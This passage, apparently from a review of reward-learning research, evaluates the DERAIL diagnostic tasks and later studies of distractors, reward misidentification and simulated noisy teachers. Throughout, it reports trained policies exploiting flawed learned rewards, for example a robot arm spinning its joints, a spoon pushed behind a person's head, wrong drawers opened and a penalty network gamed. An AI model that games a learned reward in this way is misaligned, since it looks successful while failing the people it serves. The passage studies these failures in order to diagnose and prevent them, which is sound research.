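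The results fit the derivation when the tasks are sorted by how they end. On those four robots, an episode stops early if the robot falls or leaves a safe range of positions, so a preference for long episodes helps the robot learn to stay up. HalfCheetah and Reacher run for a fixed number of steps, so the sign should make no difference there. The either-sign reward and the always-negative reward both did well on these two tasks and no others. The four tasks where the positive form had an advantage all resemble EarlyTerm+, and none of the six resembles EarlyTerm−. A researcher who chose a reward formula from these results would have picked the positive form, which makes an agent avoid finishing any task with a goal.

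## What happened when common algorithms were run on the tasks

RiskyPath, EarlyTerm and InitShift come with predictions derived from formulas. Freire and colleagues ran programs on these three tasks and six others. Most of the programs were open-source implementations, so the results are evidence about that software as well as the formulas.

### The algorithms and the setup

The experiment tested six learning methods: the trajectory and causal versions of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, behavioral cloning, GAIL, AIRL, and learning from comparisons. The two maximum entropy programs could run only on small worlds with discrete states and actions and a fixed episode length. The baseline was PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the true reward.

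Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL: one from an early version of the *imitation* library, one from research code by AIRL lead author Justin Fu, and one from Stable Baselines, a general reinforcement learning package. They ran AIRL in the first two. For comparison learning and the *imitation* version of AIRL, they tried both a learned reward that depends only on the state and one that also depends on the action.

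Each program trained for 500,000 time steps from each of 15 random starting points. The methods that learn from demonstrations also received 500,000 steps of optimal behavior. The demonstrations came from value iteration, which computes the best policy exactly, in small discrete worlds and from a hand-written policy elsewhere. For comparison learning, a program compared trajectories by their true reward, without error. Freire and colleagues did not tune the algorithms and left most settings at their defaults. They scaled the scores so that random behavior gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1.

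### Predictions and results

| Task | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | The trajectory version gambles and the causal version does not | The trajectory version scored low and the causal version scored well |
| RiskyPath | Methods that judge one state-action pair at a time avoid the gamble | They did |
| EarlyTerm | An always-positive reward succeeds on EarlyTerm+ and does worse than random on EarlyTerm− | GAIL from the library and from Stable Baselines did this |
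| EarlyTerm | An always-negative reward does the reverse | Fu's GAIL did this |
| InitShift | Learning from demonstrations does no better than chance, and worse if the reward depends on the action | Action-dependent rewards scored below random, state-only rewards closer to it |
| InitShift | Comparisons solve the task | Comparison learning was the only method that succeeded |

Every prediction was correct in direction. This mainly confirms that the tasks work as intended, since their designers already knew about most of these flaws. RiskyPath provides the cleanest comparison because both maximum entropy programs came from the same library.

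The EarlyTerm result matters most in practice, because two researchers who applied different implementations of GAIL to a task with a goal could have reached opposite conclusions about the method.

The size of an EarlyTerm score is harder to interpret. An episode lasts between 2 and 10 steps, and a random policy lasts 3.875 steps on average. A program that always leaves at the first chance therefore scores (2 − 3.875)/(10 − 3.875), or about −0.31, on EarlyTerm+. A program that never leaves scores (−10 + 3.875)/(−2 + 3.875), or about −3.27, on EarlyTerm−. Both programs do as badly as possible on their task, but the second score is about ten times as far below zero. Freire and colleagues cut off EarlyTerm− scores at −1 to keep them in a range similar to the other tasks, which removes much of this difference.

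On EarlyTerm, some comparison-learning runs matched the demonstrator and others did no better than random. The program compared segments of equal length, and every state in EarlyTerm has the same reward, so any two segments tie and the teacher's answers contain no information about whether to prolong the episode. The agent keeps the arbitrary reward its network started with, which in such a small world sometimes produces the best behavior. More runs would make the average more precise, but it would still mix lucky and unlucky starting points.

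### Five tests of capability

**Branching** tests exploration. The agent makes ten choices between two actions, and any wrong choice leads to a dead end with no reward. A random policy succeeds on average once in 1,024 episodes, or about 49 times in 500,000 steps. Methods that learn from demonstrations tended to do well because they can copy the path. Comparison learning, which has to find the goal several times before the teacher's answers change the learned reward much, scored lower.

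**Parabola** tests control with continuous actions. The agent moves sideways at a constant speed and adjusts its height to follow a random curve. AIRL from the library came close to the demonstrator's score, while Fu's AIRL did worse than random. (The reward formula in the appendix lacks a minus sign, so anyone who copies it will reward the agent for missing the curve.)

**LargestSum** tests whether an algorithm can handle many inputs. The agent sees 50 random numbers and must pick the half with the larger sum. Behavioral cloning matched the demonstrator, but most other methods did not. Freire and colleagues suggest that scaling GAIL and AIRL to high-dimensional tasks may be worth researching, but the task does not isolate that difficulty well. Each episode lasts one step, and the true reward depends on the action. A reward that depends only on the state gives both answers the same value,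 so the state-only methods would fail even with two numbers. Running the task at several sizes would show whether the number of inputs hurts the other methods.

**ProcGoal** tests generalization. The agent starts somewhere on a large grid and has to walk to a goal ten steps away. The default settings allow about 808,000 combinations of start and goal, but a run has fewer than 17,000 episodes, so it covers at most about 2% of them. Behavioral cloning again matched the demonstrator, while most other methods scored lower and varied widely between runs. Fu's implementation of AIRL beat the library's, though the library's usually did better.

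In **Sort**, the agent must put four random numbers in order by swapping two at a time. Even PPO, which was given the true reward, did not match the demonstrator in every run, so a low score may reflect a failure of policy search rather than reward learning. Behavioral cloning earned no reward. Comparison learning with a state-only reward scored highest among the methods that learn from human data.

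Behavioral cloning scored near 1 on some tasks and near 0 on others, with little in between. Freire and colleagues conjecture that it generalizes less well to new states than reward learning, which is biased toward goal-directed behavior. ProcGoal does not easily fit this conjecture. They suggest that its discrete states and actions make generalization easier.

Compounding errors could also explain the difference between ProcGoal and Parabola. The Parabola demonstrator is always on the curve, so the demonstrations never show how to get back to it. In ProcGoal, a wrong step only leads to another ordinary pair of positions. But this explanation fails for Sort, where a wrong swap also produces an ordinary list. Running DAgger on Parabola could test the idea, but the experiment did not include it.

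### Why comparison learning runs out of useful questions

Comparison learning scored reasonably well on average, but some runs matched the demonstrator while others did little better than random. Freire and colleagues used this problem as a case study in how to improve a program with diagnostic tasks.

The suspected problem was that the teacher saw too little variety. The program takes the trajectories for comparison from the policy it is training to maximize the current learned reward. Suppose the policy reaches a very good state for the first time. The reward network has no data about this state, so its prediction is essentially random and probably lower than its prediction for a fairly good state that the teacher has already seen. Training then moves the policy away from the new state, which stops appearing in comparisons, so the teacher can't correct the error.

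Freire and colleagues tried three changes:

- *Slower policy training.* A lower learning rate keeps the policy's behavior varied for longer.
- *Random actions.* When the program collects trajectories for comparison, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time.
- *An exploration bonus.* The agent earns extra reward for state-action pairs that are rare in the teacher's comparisons. To detect them, the program trains a second network to predict the output of a fixed random network. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar inputs, and this error determines the bonus.

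Slower training, random actions and the bonus all raised scores on Branching, though slower training did so only modestly. Random actions and the bonus also helped considerably on LargestSum, probably because the teacher saw a more even mix of right and wrong answers. The bonus did badly on Parabola and ProcGoal, and Freire and colleagues conjecture that it made the agent explore too much in these tasks' large state spaces. Random actions gave the most stable results, with scores similar to or higher than the original program's on every task.

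Random actions can correct a policy that is nearly right, but Branching is large enough that they are a poor way to find the long path to the goal from scratch. If a deterministic policy makes one wrong turn out of ten, the agent still reaches the goal in 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3%, of the trajectories it collects. With three wrong turns, it succeeds in less than 0.01%, which is worse than behaving randomly throughout.

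The case study is a good argument for fast tests, because a complex environment would have combined the exploration bonus's benefit on Branching and its harm on ProcGoal into one score. The evidence that a feedback loop caused the original failure on Branching is weaker. More exploration would also help if the original agent had never reached the goal. Recording whether the goal appeared in early comparisons, and whether the policy then moved away from it, could distinguish these explanations. The gain on LargestSum also makes that task harder to interpret, because the task is meant to test high-dimensional input and the bonus was meant to improve exploration.

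The later imitation library has an option to apply the same remedy by generating a fraction of the trajectories with partly random actions, in case the policy "explores too little and gets stuck with a wrong reward". The worked example in imitation's *Preference Comparisons* sets the fraction to 5%. Some of the same people worked on both projects, so the option may have come from the case study.

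### Algorithm, program or settings

GAIL from Stable Baselines scored below the library's GAIL on every task, and well below both other versions on four of them. Freire and colleagues concluded that implementation matters, and the results support this. The results do not show which part of the implementation is responsible, because the experiment compared whole programs, which can differ in their formulas, errors and default settings.

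A much larger study shows how much settings can matter. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) built one program that covers most of the GAIL family and has more than 50 adjustable settings, then trained over 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. Rescaling the inputs helped in some environments and hurt in others, and it often affected performance much more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. Some settings also had to be tuned together. For example, without certain techniques to restrain the discriminator, its best learning rate was at least 100 times lower than the policy's. Orsini and colleagues warn that varying one setting while fixing the others may give misleading results.

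The DERAIL scores therefore apply to particular programs as distributed. They show that the tested version of GAIL does badly on LargestSum, but not that GAIL as a method cannot handle many inputs. This limitation applies less to the EarlyTerm results, because the sign of the reward formula explains them and changing the learning rate cannot make an always-positive reward negative.

The data were also unusually plentiful. LargestSum has one-step episodes, so behavioral cloning trained on half a million correct answers, which may explain why it did so well. By contrast, Orsini and colleagues used 11 demonstrations per task and kept only every twentieth state-action pair from the demonstrations generated by programs.

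None of the DERAIL data came from humans, and this can affect which method looks best. Orsini and colleagues used both human and computer-generated demonstrations for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a robot hand. AIRL's reward formula did best with the computer-generated demonstrations, but GAIL's always-positive formula did best with the human ones. Showing the discriminator the demonstrator's actions helped when the demonstrations were computer-generated and hurt when they were human. The evidence is limited because there were only two tasks, and the human demonstrators could stop when they considered the task finished, while the learner always had to continue for 200 steps. Still, the ranking of algorithms on DERAIL might change with human data.

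### Do the scores predict results on larger tasks?

Freire and colleagues left untested their hope that passing every task predicts success on general ones, but two later studies allow a partial check.

Experiments by Orsini and colleagues support EarlyTerm. In five of their ten tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops a pen, so episodes last longer when the robot behaves better. On these tasks the always-positive reward often did best and the always-negative one worst, as on EarlyTerm+. When they added the absorbing-state fix from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, the positive reward lost its advantage. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between scores, because removing the suspected cause also removed the effect. It covers only one direction of the bias, since none of the five tasks rewards ending an episode quickly.

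The second, the 2022 robot benchmark in *imitation*, gave less encouraging results. The table shows them for three of the same methods, converted to the DERAIL scale.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AIRL | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Behavioral cloning | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

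Parabola is the DERAIL task that tests continuous actions, which all five robots require. Behavioral cloning scored near random on Parabola but at least 0.84 on every robot. The library's AIRL, with a reward that depends on both state and action, did well on Parabola and was one of the strongest and most consistent performers on DERAIL. Two years later, the library's AIRL was close to random on Ant and weak on Walker.

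These mismatches do not prove that Parabola is a bad test, because the programs and settings differed. The cloning program in DERAIL came from Stable Baselines, not from the library, and the library's developers had moved their code to a different machine learning framework. A proper test of predictive validity would run the same programs with the same settings on both sets of tasks. Still, anyone who used the Parabola scores to choose a method for these robots would have rejected behavioral cloning, which worked, and might have chosen AIRL, which failed on two of the five.

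### Later use and a criticism from 2026

Later researchers do not seem to have used the diagnostic tasks much. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for comparison learning, mentions DERAIL as a suite of "simple diagnostic tasks" but tests algorithms on walking robots and robot arms. Even the 2022 *imitation* paper, which shares several authors with DERAIL, took its five robots from the seals collection but left out the diagnostic tasks. According to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, seals had 46 stars on GitHub in June 2025, and its last code update was in September 2023. Stars are a crude measure of use, and a small set of finished tasks may not need many updates.

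Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, criticize DERAIL for testing different properties in different environments. Branching and LargestSum, for example, differ in episode length, number of inputs and type of reward, as well as in the difficulty each is meant to test. Scores of 0.9 on Branching and 0.5 on LargestSum therefore don't show that an algorithm is strong at exploration and weak at handling high-dimensional input.

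The criticism is weaker for comparisons within one task. The trajectory and causal programs ran on the same RiskyPath task, and the two versions of EarlyTerm differ only in the sign of the reward. Several other tasks have adjustable sizes, so an experimenter can vary one property and hold the rest fixed, although the main DERAIL results use only the default sizes.

Freire and colleagues computed or wrote down an optimal policy for every task in DERAIL and used it to generate demonstrations and scale the scores. Pleiss and colleagues' further objection that the optimal policy "remains opaque" is therefore mistaken.

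Pleiss and colleagues propose environments in which an experimenter can change one property at a time. They tested these environments with three reinforcement learning algorithms that receive the reward directly, so their results do not show how well the environments diagnose reward learning. The environments also all have deterministic transitions, so none of them would reveal the flaw that RiskyPath detects.

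## Experiments with irrelevant features

The remaining DERAIL task, NoisyObs, concerns distractors, which are input features that have no effect on the true reward. The two kinds of distractor cause different failures. A noise distractor varies at random, independently of everything that affects the reward. A correlated distractor tends to take particular values when the true reward is high.

### Noise and correlation

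The difference is easiest to see in a causal diagram, where an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) draw one for learning from comparisons in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Arrows run from the features that matter to the true reward, and from the true reward to the teacher's answer. No arrow runs from a distractor to the true reward. A noise distractor has no arrows, while a correlated distractor shares a cause, such as the way somebody collected the data, with a feature that matters. The learner's data include the features and the answers but not the arrows.

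Suppose a learner has the answers to 10 comparisons and looks for a single input that explains them all. A noise input has a 2 in 1,024 chance of doing so, by being higher in the preferred clip all 10 times or lower all 10 times. The chance that at least one noise input fits is about 4% with 20 noise inputs and about 62% with 500. Ten more comparisons reduce the 62% to about 0.1%, so a learner with enough data can rule out noise.

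More data may not help when an irrelevant feature is correlated with the relevant one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to pick up a large box, and in every training comparison the large box is red and the small one blue. Let s be 1 for the large box and −1 for the small one, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The rewards s, c and ½s + ½c are then identical throughout the training data, so all three would fit even a million comparisons equally well. They would also all get 100% on held-out comparisons from the same source. If the robot later faces a large blue box and a small red one, s gives the large box the higher reward, c gives the small box the higher reward, and the mixture gives a tie.

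### NoisyObs

The agent in NoisyObs starts in a corner of a 5-by-5 grid. It has 15 steps, and on each step it can move in one of four directions or stay put. Each step in the center earns a reward of 1, so the best policy returns 11. The 20 noise inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Behavioral cloning was close to optimal. Freire and colleagues suggest that supervised learning can be more robust to noise than the other methods and need less data. The result doesn't show that it needs less data, because the 500,000 steps of demonstrations amount to about 33,000 walks to the center of a tiny grid, enough for chance patterns in 20 random numbers to average out. The Stable Baselines version of GAIL did much worse than the other two versions on four tasks, including NoisyObs.

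Freire and colleagues also varied the number of noise inputs from 5 to 500 for comparison learning, using a 7-by-7 grid, 24 random starting points and 3 million time steps per run. The average return was higher with 50 noise inputs than with 5, and lower again with 500. If the task measured only robustness to noise, the return should have fallen as the noise increased.

Adding noise made the best runs worse and made the runs more alike. Suppose that with 5 noise inputs half the runs score 1 and half score 0, while with 50 every run scores 0.7. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.7, even though no run does as well as the best ones did before.

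The noise probably helped because it counteracted comparison learning's tendency to stop exploring too early. Random inputs can make the policy act differently each time it visits the same cell, so the teacher keeps seeing new behavior. They also make the true reward harder to recover, which would explain the drop at 500. Freire and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, but their case study supports it. Slower policy training, random actions and the exploration bonus all raised scores on NoisyObs, although none helps a reward network separate noise from signal.

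A low score on NoisyObs could mean that noise misled the reward network or that the program stopped exploring, so the task does not isolate one property. Adding noise makes the first problem worse but reduces the second. An experimenter could separate them by collecting all the comparisons in advance from a fixed set of varied trajectories.

Noise distractors also hurt performance in larger tasks. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) added random inputs to five simulated control tasks, with a program as the teacher. One of the robots, Cheetah, normally has 17 inputs, but it had 171 in the version with 90% noise. With a fixed number of comparisons, its scores fell as the share of noise rose. They report no benefit from moderate noise, possibly because the algorithm they used begins with a phase of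 exploration that needs no reward.

The proposed remedy, R2N, removes 80% of the connections between the inputs and the first layer of the reward network. During training it repeatedly drops the weakest connections and adds new ones where the error is most sensitive to them, so the connections gradually concentrate on useful inputs. R2N does the same in the networks that train the policy. It improved the final return of three comparison-learning algorithms on all five tasks. On Cheetah, applying it only to the reward network or only to the policy's networks worked much worse than applying it to both. Noise therefore hampers policy training as well as reward learning, which is another reason a low score on NoisyObs is hard to interpret.

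### High test accuracy, poor behavior

Tien and colleagues studied correlated features in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

To produce trajectories of varying quality, they took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. A program compared every pair among 324 trajectories by true return, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They trained a reward network on these comparisons and a policy on the learned reward, using three random starting points. Unlike in NoisyObs, a policy that stopped exploring could not affect the comparisons, because they were complete before policy training began.

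| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Test accuracy here is the share of 1,770 new comparisons, from 60 other trajectories, on which the learned reward agrees with the true one. Tien and colleagues call the combination of low test error and poor behavior *reward misidentification*. One possible cause is causal confusion, where the learned reward relies on something that accompanies success without causing it.

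The low success rates could also have come from poor policy training. To check, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward usually failed at the task but scored 45.0, while the other scored 3.4. The policy trained on the learned reward also scored higher in the other two tasks. Policy training had therefore found behavior with a high learned reward, and the fault was in the learned reward itself.

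The same check had the opposite result for HalfCheetah, a running robot. With the largest data set, the policy trained on the learned reward ran badly, but it also scored only 191 under the learned reward, compared with 816 for the good policy, so the fault was in policy training.

In Reacher, the arm learned to fold up and spin. States with fast-moving joints had a slightly higher true reward in the training data, so the learned reward put a small positive weight on joint velocity. This weight matters little at ordinary speeds, but a policy can raise the speed far beyond anything in the training data, until the velocity term outweighs the rest of the learned reward.

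Eight of the 13 inputs in Reacher are distractors, including the joint angles and velocities. Tien and colleagues removed these step by step and retrained. The policy got worse almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in. This is good evidence that the distractors caused the failure, because the experimenters varied them directly. Removing them also raised test accuracy slightly, so the comparisons contained some evidence against the distractors that the network had not fully used.

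Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the learned reward misused a relevant feature. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimeters, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The reward should depend on distance, so −|d| is a sensible term. But most training trajectories approach from the front, where −|d| and d are equal. When the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, both are −10, but when it is 10 cm behind, −|d| is still −10 while d is +10. The learned reward increased with d, so the robot moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it.

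This failure is more like InitShift than NoisyObs. The training data barely cover the states where the two candidate rewards differ, so a test set from the same source can't distinguish them either.

In the Itch Scratching task, the policy still failed after Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, added data and enlarged the reward network. It improved greatly only when they gave the network an extra input indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratch. The true reward depends on contact, force and movement since the last contact, and the network apparently could not learn this combination from the separate measurements.

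The same symptom thus had a different main cause in each task, and only Reacher gives clear evidence about distractors. More data also had mixed effects. Increasing the comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate in Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%. In Reacher, the same increase raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The data is less varied than the number of comparisons suggests, since all 52,326 come from 324 trajectories.

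Tien and colleagues also tried two common remedies. First, they added comparisons involving the newest policy's behavior and retrained, repeating this for 50 rounds. Test error stayed low but the policy still behaved poorly, though each round added only 10 trajectories. Second, they penalized the policy for leaving the training distribution, using a network trained in advance to recognize that distribution. The policy exploited flaws in that network as well, and its behavior got worse.

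### What a discriminator can memorize

GAIL is vulnerable for a different reason. Its discriminator can use any difference between the demonstrator's data and the learner's, even one unrelated to the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) point out that this gets worse as the learner improves, because once the learner moves like the demonstrator, only irrelevant differences remain.

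In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to learn to lift a red block from camera images and 100 human demonstrations. It scored one point for each step on which the task was solved, up to a maximum of 200. A version of GAIL that cuts episodes short, so that the learner's data contain few successes, scored about 165. When a blue and a green block that had nothing to do with the task were added, the same method scored about 30. GAIL's discriminator, which is trained to tell the demonstrations from the learner's behavior, had memorized where the blocks stood at the start of the 100 demonstrations, and it classified any other arrangement as the learner's.

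In a matched control, Żołna and colleagues left the extra blocks in place but started the learner's training episodes from block positions taken from the demonstrations. The discriminator could no longer use these positions to tell the learner's episodes from the demonstrator's, and GAIL did much better. The extra blocks had therefore hurt GAIL mainly by making the demonstrator's episodes identifiable.

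The paper's own method, TRAIL, uses the first 10 frames of each episode, when neither the demonstrator nor the learner has done much yet. Any difference between the demonstrator's early frames and the learner's is probably irrelevant to the task, so TRAIL penalizes the discriminator for telling them apart. TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks.

Held-out data exposed this failure but not the ones in Reacher and Feeding. GAIL's discriminator gave the training demonstrations scores near 1 but classified 25 new demonstrations as coming from the learner. The block positions were random, so they would have been noise with unlimited demonstrations. With only 100 demonstrations, each arrangement of blocks identified a particular one. Whether a feature acts as noise or as a correlated distractor can therefore depend on the amount of data. NoisyObs is unlikely to reveal this kind of memorization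 because it has tens of thousands of demonstrations and a tiny input.

### Reversing the correlation

Hwang and colleagues built four simulated tasks that let the experimenter set the strength of the correlation, which none of the tasks in Tien and colleagues' study do. A robot arm has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always has the same color within a task, and in the test the colors are swapped. The table shows the accuracy of a standard reward network trained on comparisons for one task at a time.

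| Task | Larger cube in training | Images, same colors | Images, swapped colors | Numerical inputs, swapped colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | red | 83.3% | 16.7% | 54.0% |
| Push | blue | 100% | 61.0% | 98.7% |
| Place | blue | 98.0% | 46.0% | 83.0% |
| Pull | red | 100% | 5.3% | 86.7% |

A network that used only color would reverse every answer when the colors were swapped, so an accuracy of 83.3% would become 16.7%. This happened in Pick with images, and nearly happened in Pull. With numerical inputs the correlation was also perfect, but the networks relied on it much less. Which feature a network uses therefore depends on how easily it can extract each feature from the input, as well as on the training data.

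The comparisons for a single task contain no evidence that size matters and color does not. If the person had wanted the red cube, the answers in Pick would have been the same. As in InitShift, a better algorithm cannot recover information that the data lack. Hwang and colleagues supplied the missing information by attaching a short reason, "the cube is larger", to each comparison. Their method turns the reason into a direction in the network's internal representation and trains the part of the reward along that direction to explain the preference. One version also requires the rest of the reward to be equal for the two trajectories.

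When trained on images from all four tasks, this method scored at least 96% on every task with swapped colors. Some of the gain came from combining the tasks, because the larger cube is red in two of them and blue in the other two. Combining the tasks alone raised a standard network's score from 16.7% to 53.3% on Pick and from 5.3% to 58.7% on Pull. In a related experiment with numerical inputs, increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the standard methods. Programs generated all the comparisons and reasons, so the results don't show how well the method works with reasons people give.

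Carefully chosen comparisons can also help. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated a robot that learns from 10 demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Four other objects, such as an apple and a fork, have no effect on the true reward, but by chance some of them appear to matter in the demonstrations. The method uses a language model to judge which objects are irrelevant and sets their weights close to zero. It also discards what the demonstrations suggest about relevant features that the demonstrator neglected, then collects comparisons between trajectories chosen to differ in those features.

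The method beat standard question selection by an average of 13.0% after five questions across this task and a similar one near a stove. A version that corrected only the irrelevant objects gained less. Merker and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement came from discarding misleading evidence about relevant features. Such evidence was also the problem in Feeding. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected starting point and an explanation of what to look for improved the learned reward. This test was easier than ordinary use because the researchers told the participants what the robot should do and gave the program the correct list of neglected features.

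### Which test resembles failures in larger systems

The failures found in larger robot systems look more like those in Reacher and the cube tasks than those in NoisyObs. The best evidence is from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Robometer, a large reward model that scores video frames of a robot against a written instruction. Training a policy with Robometer to open the middle drawer of a cabinet raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training the same policy on the simulator's own record of success raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

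A drawer sliding open is a correlated feature because it normally accompanies success, whichever drawer the instruction names. Robometer still passed the usual accuracy check, scoring a random success above a random failure with probability 0.85. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the probability was 0.54, barely better than chance. The average hid this problem because wrong-drawer failures made up only about 17% of failures, and the probability for the rest was 0.91 (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85).

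Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a formula for the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the initial one. If p₀(c) is the initial share of attempts with outcome c, r is the learned reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the share after training is

$$p(c) \propto p_0(c)\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\right]$$

Initially, 17% of attempts succeeded, 14% opened the wrong drawer and 69% failed in other ways. These outcomes had average scores of 0.64, 0.61 and about 0.18. If β is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score for its outcome, the shares become 30%, 23% and 47%. Wrong-drawer failures become more common along with successes, even though successes score higher. Anyone who watched only the success rate would miss this increase in failures and conclude that training was going well.

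The formula provides a test that needs no training. The experimenter runs the initial policy, labels the outcomes, and checks whether wrong-object failures score above the average of the attempts they could replace. The test's prediction was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In a block-stacking task, they predicted that the policy would learn to stack the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. The rate of wrong-cube stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

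The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Policies trained in simulation with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% for the initial policy and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's record. To fix this, Luo and colleagues edited the simulated scene after each attempt, returning every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and had Robometer score the new images. This removed the increase in simulation and most of it on the robot. Like the removal of distractors in Reacher, this intervention provides direct evidence of the cause.

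The evidence covers only a few robot tasks, but the same causal structure also appears in language reward models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists response length among the features that can affect the learned reward without affecting the true one. Noise distractors are a real problem for robots with many useless inputs, but they mostly slow learning and lower scores, which an experimenter can see. Passing NoisyObs is therefore little reason to trust a learned reward in a larger system, where the more dangerous features are those that accompany success in both the training and the test data.

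## Simulated teachers compared with real people

In most of the distractor experiments the teacher's answers were correct, and the difficulty came from the learner's inputs. Real people answer inconsistently, overlook things and demonstrate clumsily. To test whether an algorithm can cope with such errors, researchers usually replace the person with a program that makes errors they have chosen. A program answers instantly, and the experimenter knows the true reward behind its answers. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of comparison learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves. The value of much of the evidence therefore depends on how closely these programs resemble people.

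### How to build an imperfect demonstrator or teacher

A simulated noisy demonstrator is usually made from a good policy. Tien and colleagues replaced some of the policy's actions with random ones, while *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the states and actions of a finished recording. If a random action makes a robot drop a cup, its hand is empty for the rest of the demonstration, but an edited recording can show the cup out of the hand at one step and back in it at the next. Random actions are closer to human slips in this respect, because a person's slip also affects what happens afterward.

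For teachers who compare clips, *B-Pref* offers a model with several adjustable faults. The probability that the teacher prefers clip i to clip j is

$$P(\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^j_t, a^j_t)\right)}$$

where r is the true reward and H is the number of steps in a clip. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with two additions. The rationality constant β multiplies the gap between the two totals. At β = 0 the teacher guesses, and as β grows the teacher approaches perfect accuracy. The discount γ gives the last step of a clip a weight of 1, the step before it a weight of γ, the one before that γ², and so on. An ordinary return discounts later rewards, but this formula discounts earlier ones, because it models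 a person who remembers the end of a clip best.

The program first checks whether both clips' totals are below a threshold, and if so, it skips the question. If not, and the totals differ by less than a second threshold, it records a tie. Otherwise it draws an answer from the formula and reverses that answer with probability ε.

For example, a robot might earn 1 for each step it walks and 0 for each step it lies on the ground. In clip A, which lasts 50 steps, the robot walks for the first 27 steps and then falls, for a true total of 27. In clip B, also 50 steps, it lies on the ground for 25 steps and then walks for 25, for a true total of 25. Both thresholds are a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip. A policy with an average return of 600 over 1,000 steps earns an average of 30 over 50 steps, so both thresholds are 3.

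| Teacher | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0 | A, always |
| Random choice | β = 1 | A, 88% of the time (the gap is 2) |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | B, always (the weighted totals are 0.83 and 9.28) |
| Skips questions | skips if both totals are below 3 | A, always (27 is above 3) |
| Declares ties | tie if the totals differ by less than 3 | Tie |
| Makes mistakes | ε = 0.1 | A, 90% of the time |

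Each teacher differs from the perfect one in a single setting, which lets an experimenter attribute a drop in score to one fault. The settings can also be combined. A teacher with β = 1 and ε = 0.1 would choose A in 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 80%, of cases. (The appendix prints ε = 0 for the teacher who makes mistakes, which would make it perfect. The main text has the correct value of 0.1.)

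Random choice and mistakes look similar in the table only because the two clips have similar totals. If clip A's total were 37, the random-choice teacher would be wrong less than once in 100,000 questions, while the mistaken teacher would still be wrong once in ten. Metz and colleagues prefer the random-choice kind of error, so they add noise to the rewards before comparing them, which makes their teacher err mainly on clips of similar quality. If the noise in each total had a standard deviation of 2, their teacher would get the original pair wrong about 24% of the time and the easier pair almost never. People probably make both kinds of error, since a person can misjudge a close call or press the wrong key.

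The effect of the constant β also depends on the scale of a task's rewards. If a designer multiplied every reward by ten, the gap in the example would be 20 and the random-choice teacher would almost never err. *B-Pref* adapts its thresholds to each task's rewards but keeps β at 1, so its random-choice teacher may be much noisier on one task than on another.

### Wrong answers and how to filter them

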